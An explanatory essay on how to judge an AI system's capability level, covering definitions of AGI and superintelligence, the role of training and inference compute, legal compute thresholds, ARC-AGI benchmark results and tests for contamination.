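# How to judge the capability level of an AI system: superintelligence, computing power and the costs of getting it wrong

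## What it means to call an AI system superintelligent

An AI system is usually called superintelligent if it far exceeds human abilities across virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that performs at roughly the median human level on most such tasks is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Both terms compare a machine with people, but writers disagree about which people and tasks to use and how wide the margin should be. Two careful assessors can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a system from the same test results.

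### Models, agents and tests

A model is a very large mathematical function that runs on a computer and turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Billions of adjustable numbers inside the model determine what output each input produces. Training sets these numbers. During training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images or practice problems and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Inference means running the finished model on new inputs. Both stages use compute, meaning calculations performed by the hardware, and a developer can use more of it at either stage, for instance by letting a finished model work on a problem for an hour instead of a second.

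An agent is a model with software around it that lets it act. The software passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats this until the task is complete. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare systems. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

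A system's capability is what it can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, which can differ widely from its tendency, or what it does in ordinary use. A model that could write a working computer virus may refuse every request for one because its developer trained it to refuse, and a tester who counted the refusals as failures would wrongly report that it lacked the skill. Clumsy prompting also hides ability. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) gave the example of the image generator DALL-E 2 in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on "levels of AGI". They rated it expert in principle but perhaps only "competent" in practice, since most users could not prompt it well enough to get its best work. They argued that a definition of AGI should rest on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, and should leave out how the system does it and whether it is conscious.

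### Better than whom, at what, with what, and how fast?

As Aguilera Briones (2026) pointed out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Those conditions are mostly tools and time. Before looking at any results, then, an assessor has to decide whom the system is being compared with, on which tasks, with what tools, and in how much time.

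The choice of definition alone can decide whether a system counts as AGI. One claim is that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones checked this claim against five families of definition, and only the performance-based family supported it. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological test profiles or the speed of learning new skills did not, and the economic family was inconclusive for lack of evidence that the systems replace workers. The comparison also includes a sixth position, under which the question has no yes-or-no answer. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and one person chose and scored the definitions, so the exercise shows that verdicts can diverge but does not measure how often they do.

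In the United States, the word has recently gained another use, as the federal government's name for AI of any kind. An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?*, but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. In early December some agencies still said AI, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the official name conflicted with the ordinary sense of an intellect beyond human ability. In federal documents the term covers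 even the most modest forecasting program, so it doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

### A score over every possible task

The most ambitious way to define intelligence is to include all tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expresses this as a formula.

Their setting has an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and so on. In one of their examples someone tosses two coins again and again, and before each toss settles the player guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins have a bias, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Chess fits the same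 mould, and with a little imagination so does writing a novel. The score of an agent π is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, capped at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a tiny program can print it, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly have no short program. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

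Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight for two reasons. The list of environments is infinite, so equal weights would not add up to anything usable. The other reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers perfectly and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted a score that rewards the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection points to a real gap in Legg and Hutter's argument, because anyone who doubts that simple environments deserve extra weight has no reason to accept the resulting ranking.

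Nobody can compute the score, because finding the shortest program for a given environment would require trying all the shorter candidates, some of which run forever, and no general method can tell which ones those are. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by generating random programs in a miniature programming language and treating each program as an environment. They averaged the agent's rewards across these environments, discarding any program that ran past 1,000 steps in a single turn. The score still depends on the choice of language. A language built around lists gives list-like environments short programs, which makes them common in the sample, so a limited agent that handles lists well will look more intelligent than it would under a language built around logical rules.

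The formula does show clearly how broad a system's abilities are. Legg and Hutter reckon that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would get a very low score. They rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked so far, because that program learns something in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

### Levels set against people

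Definitions meant for practical use compare AI systems with people instead of considering all possible tasks. Morris and colleagues sort systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. A narrow system handles a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

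| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
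| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None (a system here would be a superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system with fluent, literate adults. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most tasks, and may reach a higher level on some. Morris and colleagues supplied no list of tasks and declined to say what share of them a system must pass. They also left undecided whether the people in the comparison may use tools, though they leaned toward yes for self-driving cars, since a driver without any modern safety aids is not a very relevant comparison. The levels set no time limit.

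*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of tasks from psychology. It divides cognition into ten abilities, each worth ten points, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results.

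| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

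The GPT-5 column shows a jagged profile, a pattern of ability that is above the human level in some areas and below it in others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new information from recent experience, such as the gist of a story or a correction from a user. The total score hides this gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average can make a system look broadly capable despite catastrophic deficits in essential faculties. The objection seems right, since a person who could not form new memories would need constant help even if they were very good at algebra. The scale also stops at the level of one well-educated adult, not the pooled knowledge of all such adults, so it can measure progress toward AGI but not anything beyond it.

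### Above the human level

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom imagined a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence consists of a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

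Adding hardware more or less directly increases an AI system's speed and the number of copies that can run. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists faster processing and perfect copying among the advantages of digital minds that grow with compute. The quality of a system's thinking is harder to improve by adding hardware, or at least the improvement is harder to confirm. If a thousand copies of a mediocre system finish a large job overnight, that demonstrates speed and numbers but shows little about whether any copy could solve a problem that defeats a good human expert.

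The same report, from June 2026, sets the strictest standard discussed here. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word superintelligence for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Their comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them in about a tenth of the time or less.

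The definition specifies 2010 technology because people with better tools can do more, so "the human level" rises as technology improves. Without a fixed date, humans could, in the extreme case, match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the task. Experts limited to the computers of 2010 cannot do that in ten years. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans makes virtually no difference to its performance. They did not adopt this definition because it might set a much higher standard and because it wrongly suggests that people would be superfluous, when someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

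This standard is the only one that covers all four questions, but nobody can run the contest, because twenty thousand people working for ten years is 200,000 person-years of work per problem. An assessor has to look for substitutes, such as a question that a research field has already worked on for a decade without success. Such questions are easiest to find where specialists agree on what counts as a solution, above all in mathematics, and success there is weak evidence that a system can run a company or negotiate a treaty.

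### Is there one thing to measure, and are people the right ruler?

Some critics think the concept of superintelligence rests on a mistake. Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that, whatever intelligence is, no one has justified the assumption that it comes in amounts. The argument draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that psychology had assigned numbers to attributes without separately showing that those attributes have the structure of a quantity. An IQ score, for instance, shows where a person stands relative to other people, but it isn't measured in units of intelligence.

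In 1904, Charles Spearman gave what Brock calls the serious reply. Children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and Spearman inferred a common factor behind all the results. His evidence came from people, and whether machines show the same pattern is a separate question. A profile with 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage is a reason to be cautious about using one score to represent the rest.

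A claim of superintelligence does not require measuring how far ahead a system is. To establish that a system outperforms every expert at translation, chess and predicting the shapes of proteins, an assessor needs only a ranking for each task. If the system came first on virtually all tasks, there would be little need to combine the results into one score. The question of how to combine them matters for jagged systems, which lead on some tasks and trail on others. One option is to report each ability separately. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes nine scales of five levels each, for abilities ranging from language and social interaction to vision and handling objects. Its first ratings put the best language models at about level 3 for language and ChatGPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction. Those models are now old, so the ratings are more dated than the scales.

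The other objection accepts that capability can be measured but rejects humans as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever. Carlsen is not good at chess compared with the best computers, and he looks good only because people in general are bad at it. Evolution fitted humans for a particular range of tasks, and on this view we call ourselves general because we cannot see what lies outside that range. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one has enough of these, and that within real limits people can handle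 only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They would rather measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, which is somewhat similar to the researcher François Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency.

We ask whether a system is superintelligent largely to find out whether people could still check its work, compete with it or stop it. For that purpose, the comparison with people is the one that matters, even though human beings are probably a poor definition of "general".

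People also change their standard for intelligence as machines meet it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts how chess served as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue won, and then mattered much less in the discussion. The article adds that machines seem uneven to us partly because we judge evenness by our own abilities. An assessor can at least guard against a shifting standard by writing it down before seeing the results.

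### A chess engine and a frontier model

Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, sits at the top level of the scheme by Morris and colleagues, as a "superhuman narrow AI". It would score close to zero on the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues, because chess is not among the ten abilities and Stockfish cannot read a sentence, recognise a picture or remember a story. The DeepMind standard excludes Stockfish for lack of breadth, just as Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go.

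Frontier models of 2026 are harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues list some of these models' recent feats: proving that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time; producing a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups; translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks; and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

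By the levels of Morris and colleagues, a system with feats like these is superhuman at some tasks but still short of "Competent AGI" overall. Genewein and colleagues place current models similarly, as already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". On the ten-ability test, a successor to GPT-5 would earn no extra points for settling open conjectures, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025. It would raise its total mainly through better memory and perception. Under the DeepMind standard, the proofs are the right kind of evidence, since they settle questions that a research community had left open, but they cover only a small part of "virtually all tasks", so the model does not qualify. Two people could therefore agree on what the model did, yet one could call it superintelligent by looking only at its mathematics, and the other could deny that it has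 reached the level of an ordinary adult by looking only at its memory.

The DeepMind standard specifies exactly what the human side may use, including the year of its computers. It limits the machine's side only by time, and it allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Yet Genewein and colleagues describe today's most impressive results as achievable only with a great deal of money and compute. A model that produces such results would do far less with a few dollars' worth of computing, so a judgment of its level is incomplete without the budget.

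## What computing power shows and does not show

Developers measure the computation used to train or run an AI system in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The largest training runs use more than 10^25 FLOP. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, so a high FLOP count is some evidence of a capable model. But this evidence is indirect, because the count measures what went into the system, and two systems with the same count can differ a great deal in what they can do.

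### From compute to capability

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss of each one. Loss is a number that is high when a model gives low probability to the words that actually come next in a text. For models that made good use of their training compute C, the loss L followed a simple curve:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and developers use them to predict how well a large model will do before they pay to train it.

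A scaling law for loss does not predict which skills will appear at which point. Genewein and colleagues describe such laws as highly predictive over a limited range and note that simple ones sometimes break down. The laws also assume that the way models are built and trained stays the same. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

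To allow for better recipes, forecasters use effective compute, the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to get the same result. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly rates. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times as many calculations per dollar each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third:

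1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Multiplied together, the three factors imply that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, which is rounded down to 10. The first two factors give 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs. The remaining factor of 3 comes from ideas, so effective compute combines computing power and ideas, which an assessor is trying to separate.

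Effective compute is also a loose estimate. Genewein and colleagues cite another measurement that puts algorithmic gains at 6 times a year, which would raise the growth in effective compute to 22.5 times a year. Over three years, the lower rate gives growth of about 1,400 times and the higher one about 11,400. Researchers also work out the algorithmic factor from test scores, by finding how little compute a new method needs to match an old result, so effective compute isn't independent evidence that a new model is good.

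### Compute thresholds in law

Two laws nevertheless classify models by raw training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations.

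A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

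Lawmakers had good reasons to choose training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and reaching the thresholds costs so much that the rules do not affect most universities and small firms. But training compute is a poor measure of capability, and it gets worse as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 will take less than 4 × 10^24 in 2028, which is below both thresholds.

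Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model of seven billion parameters on worked solutions from its larger reasoning model, R1. The small model solved about 55% of the problems on a hard American mathematics contest, compared with about 9% for OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. Counting only the compute used to train the small model leaves out most of the compute that produced its skill.

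Neither threshold measures inference compute. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a page of results on the foundation's well-known puzzles, shows the same model solving 46% of them at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.4% at its highest, with identical training compute. The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, which is a sensible precaution. The threshold works best as a rule for choosing which models to examine first.

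### What more hardware buys

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over brains that grow with compute:

- **Input and output speed.** Today's models can take in several books in seconds.
- **Processing speed.** More hardware can speed up each step of a calculation or run more steps in parallel.
- **Memory.** Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and models already memorise large parts of the internet.
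- **Independence from any one machine.** Operators can move a system to a better computer, perhaps even while it runs.
- **Exact copying.** Operators can duplicate a system together with everything it has learned, and pause or restore the copies as they need them.
- **Shared experience.** Copies can exchange records of what they have done, or even the raw adjustments that training makes to their parameters.

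Most of these add speed or numbers, not quality. Shared experience is the most likely exception, because training a model on what its copies learned changes the model itself. If the model stays fixed, the main way to get a better answer from more hardware is to make more attempts.

### A hundred attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a certain problem 2% of the time. A single attempt fails with probability 0.98. If the attempts are independent, a hundred of them all fail with probability 0.98^100, which is about 0.13, so the probability of at least one success is:

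1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

If a model has a 2% chance of passing each task on every attempt, and does not improve between attempts, its reported score depends on how many attempts the tester allows. A tester who allows one attempt will report about 2%, while one who counts the best of 100 will report 87%. With 228 attempts, the score rises to 99%.

On average, only two of the hundred answers are right, and they still have to be identified. Choosing at random brings the success rate back to 2%. Choosing the most common answer works if the mistakes are scattered, but fails if thirty attempts give the same wrong answer. A very accurate checker does better. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. It will pass about two right answers and five wrong ones, so an answer it accepts has only a 29% chance of being right. If it accepts only one in a thousand wrong answers, the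 chance rises to 95%.

How much computing power can improve results varies by field. Programmers can run code against tests, and mathematicians can have a computer check a formal proof. Nobody has a program that picks the best of a hundred marketing plans, and trying all of them on real customers would take years.

The arithmetic also depends on how the model's successes are spread across problems. A model that averages 2% on a benchmark could have a small chance of solving each problem, or it could always solve the same two problems in a hundred and never the rest. In the second case, the score stays at 2% even after ten thousand attempts. A tester can tell which case applies only by running the extra attempts.

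### A table of answers and a measure of learning

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes the extreme case of replacing thought with storage. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour and store them in a machine. Whenever a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block held that it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because all the cleverness came from the programmers. On this argument, behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, because it also matters how the system produces that behaviour.

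Nobody could build a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation. If only ten words were plausible at each point, a hundred-word conversation could go 10^100 different ways, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has used this kind of reasoning against the lookup-table argument. A machine small enough to exist cannot store every reply, so if it keeps up a long unscripted conversation, it must work out most of its replies. That seems right for open-ended conversation, but it doesn't apply to a fixed test, because a table that covers 400 published puzzles needs only 400 entries.

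François Chollet, the researcher whose measure of skill acquisition came up earlier, proposed a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a lookup table could not satisfy. Chollet argued that skill at a task reveals little by itself, since a developer can buy as much of it as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. What counts is how efficiently a system turns what it already has into skill at something new. In simplified form:

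intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Block's machine has an enormous amount of prior knowledge and never generalises, so it scores zero on Chollet's formula. The formula measures how efficiently a system uses information and doesn't include compute. A system could learn a game from very few moves while using a great deal of electricity, so anyone who cares about compute or electricity has to measure them separately.

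### o3 and the first ARC-AGI test

Chollet built a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver must work out the rule that turns one into the other, which is different for every puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize keeps some of the puzzles private, on the principle that the test taker must not know what the test will be.

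For years language models did badly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) put GPT-3 at 0% and GPT-4o at 5%. In December 2024 the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at two levels of compute:

| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

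The high setting used about 172 times as much compute and roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The dollar figures are much less reliable than the ratio. They are based on a later price list for a related model, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next version of the test, estimated $200 and $20,000 for the same two runs.

ARC Prize concluded that o3's result was more than brute force, and that nobody could have got it by giving GPT-4 more compute. The first claim is well supported, because o3 already scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle. The second needs qualifying, because more compute can raise a model's score a great deal if there is a way to choose between its attempts. GPT-4o got 5% by answering directly, but earlier in 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt used it to solve about half of a public set. He had it write about 8,000 small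 programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the example grids. ARC Prize itself mentions that plain enumeration of possible programs had reached up to 50% years before. Anyone with enough hardware could therefore have solved about half of the test.

### Plotting score against cost

An assessor can separate the effect of compute from that of better methods by plotting score against cost per task. Running the same model with increasing amounts of reasoning produces a curve that shows how much the score changes with extra compute. If a new system scores higher at the same cost, the curve has shifted because of better methods, more training or a lower price.

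The table shows this for ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as the first test but harder puzzles. The mid-2025 rows come from a comparison by ARC Prize. The late-2025 rows come from its end-of-year report, except for GPT-5.2, whose figures come from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | o3 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Mid-2025 | o3-pro | 4.9% | $7.55 |
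| Late 2025 | Winning competition entry | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software that refines its answers | 54% | $30 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, highest effort | 61.4% | $0.04 |

OpenAI's o3-pro cost nine times as much as o3 and scored slightly lower. The gap is about two puzzles out of 120, so it is safest to assume that the extra money brought no improvement. The DeepSeek model beat the refined Gemini system at less than a seven-hundredth of the price. On the older ARC-AGI-1, it scored 89% at 2 cents a puzzle. That beat o3's high setting at about 1/228,000 of the listed cost, and even compared with o3's cheap setting, the price fell 1,300-fold in nineteen months. Hardware improves far more slowly than that. Better models account for much of the fall, along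 with lower profit margins and more practice on puzzles of this type.

Comparisons at equal cost are just as useful among the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a combined index of benchmarks at about 15% of the cost per task. A buyer who looked only at the scores would call the two models equal. Because prices are a commercial decision, the number of tokens a model produces per task is a useful second measure.

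The ARC Prize competition restricts inference compute by requiring entries to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Such gains can come from system design. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a rival entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors and twelve hours of running time. Several agents independently write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

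The rule limits only what happens during the test. Frieder's system is built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware, and someone else had already paid to train that model. By contrast, Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The small model scores well above GPT-4o's old result, but it can do nothing except ARC puzzles and gets only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

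### What would a person cost?

The costs in the chart can be compared with what ARC Prize paid people, which was about $5 per puzzle on the first test. At either setting, o3 cost more than that, while the DeepSeek model costs 250 times less than a person. On the second test, participants received $5 per puzzle plus an attendance fee of at least $115, and GPT-5.2 cost less than the $5 alone.

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are new to the game, which brings the test closer to Chollet's idea of learning from little experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% for a total of $18,817. ARC Prize's human players cost roughly $18 per completed game, so the same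 money would have paid for about a thousand games, far more than the test contains.

In a run at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. It learned these games from less experience than people need, but at a much higher price. But the action count starts when the game does, so it excludes what the model learned in training. Human players also bring a lifetime of experience, and nobody has measured the two on a common scale.

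### Does more compute keep helping on new problems?

Extra reasoning usually brings smaller and smaller gains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as reasoning time grows. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives an example from July, in which raising that model's effort from high to maximum lifted its ARC-AGI-2 score from 88.3% to 90.4% and left its ARC-AGI-1 score unchanged. Scores that level off near the top of a test are hard to interpret because there is little left to gain, so a new kind of problem is more informative.

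ARC Prize's *Results* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. The maximum reasoning setting did not close the gap, but changing the software around the model did, at least on the published games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6's score on those games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Part of the rise comes from repeated attempts, because the team used more reasoning to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. This uses the score to check the model's work, which a system could not do on a real problem.

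By the autumn, the leading models had nearly perfect scores, but scores differed greatly between two test set-ups. In the standard set-up, only the notes the model writes carry over from one move to the next. The provider's own set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, provider's set-up | ARC-AGI-3, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
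| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The GPT-6 Astra results list the cost of each setting, and they show why a reasoning setting should not be treated as a measure of compute. In the standard set-up, the maximum setting scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, while the run with reasoning switched off scored 35.2% and cost $49,791. The whole run cost less when the model thought longer about each move. At the "high" setting, changing the set-up raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost by more than half. An assessor who sees a low score should try better software before concluding that the model needs more compute or has reached its limit.

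ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, which Faisal says will require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### If compute buys the result, does the difference matter?

Some object that the amount of compute a system used is irrelevant to safety, and for harm that the system can already do, they are right. If an AI system finds a way into a hospital's network, the hospital is no better off for learning that the system needed ten thousand attempts. A test for dangerous abilities should therefore allow as much compute as a rich and determined attacker could afford. Brute force is effective for finding software flaws, since the attacker can run each candidate attack on a private copy of the program and see whether it works.

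High cost also protects only briefly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year depending on the estimate.

The source of an ability matters for predicting what a system will do next. An ability that relies on repeated attempts works only where failures do little harm to the attempt and success can be checked reliably. An attacker guessing a password on a live system gets locked out after a few tries, and a fraudster who sends a company's accountant a hundred clumsy messages will raise suspicion after the first few. A system that succeeds on the first attempt avoids both problems. The source of the ability also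 affects what governments can do about it. They have few places to search for an attacker who needs a data centre full of chips, but they can't narrow the search this way if the attack runs on one graphics card.

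## Testing whether a system reasons or recalls

A model that answers a question correctly may have seen the answer during training. It may have used a clue in the test that gives away the answer even to a model without the skill being tested. Or it may have worked the answer out by a method that carries over to new questions, which is roughly what people mean by reasoning. Testers can't tell these apart from a single right answer, so they change the question and see whether the score holds. A memorised answer doesn't help with a new question, and a shortcut stops working once the tester removes the clue, but a general method should still work after both changes.

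Reasoning and recall are rarely easy to separate. A model can blend the answers to several similar questions from its training data, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Reasoning also needs memory, since even an expert physicist starts a calculation from remembered formulas. In practice, testers measure how far a question can differ from the training material before the system starts to fail.

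### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Developers can search their data for the questions, but a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually can't see the data, but they can compare a model's scores on an old test with its scores on a newer one of similar difficulty.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 problems from a hard American mathematics contest for school students in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models did worse on the 2025 problems, although human contestants did better on them. Contamination is a plausible explanation, since the 2024 problems and solutions had been online for longer. The result is only weak evidence of contamination, because each year's contest has just 30 problems, and problems that people find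 easy can still be hard for a model.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Testers can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing questions that have never appeared anywhere. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems, collected from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors changed the conditions of a calculation in one of their recent papers, so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

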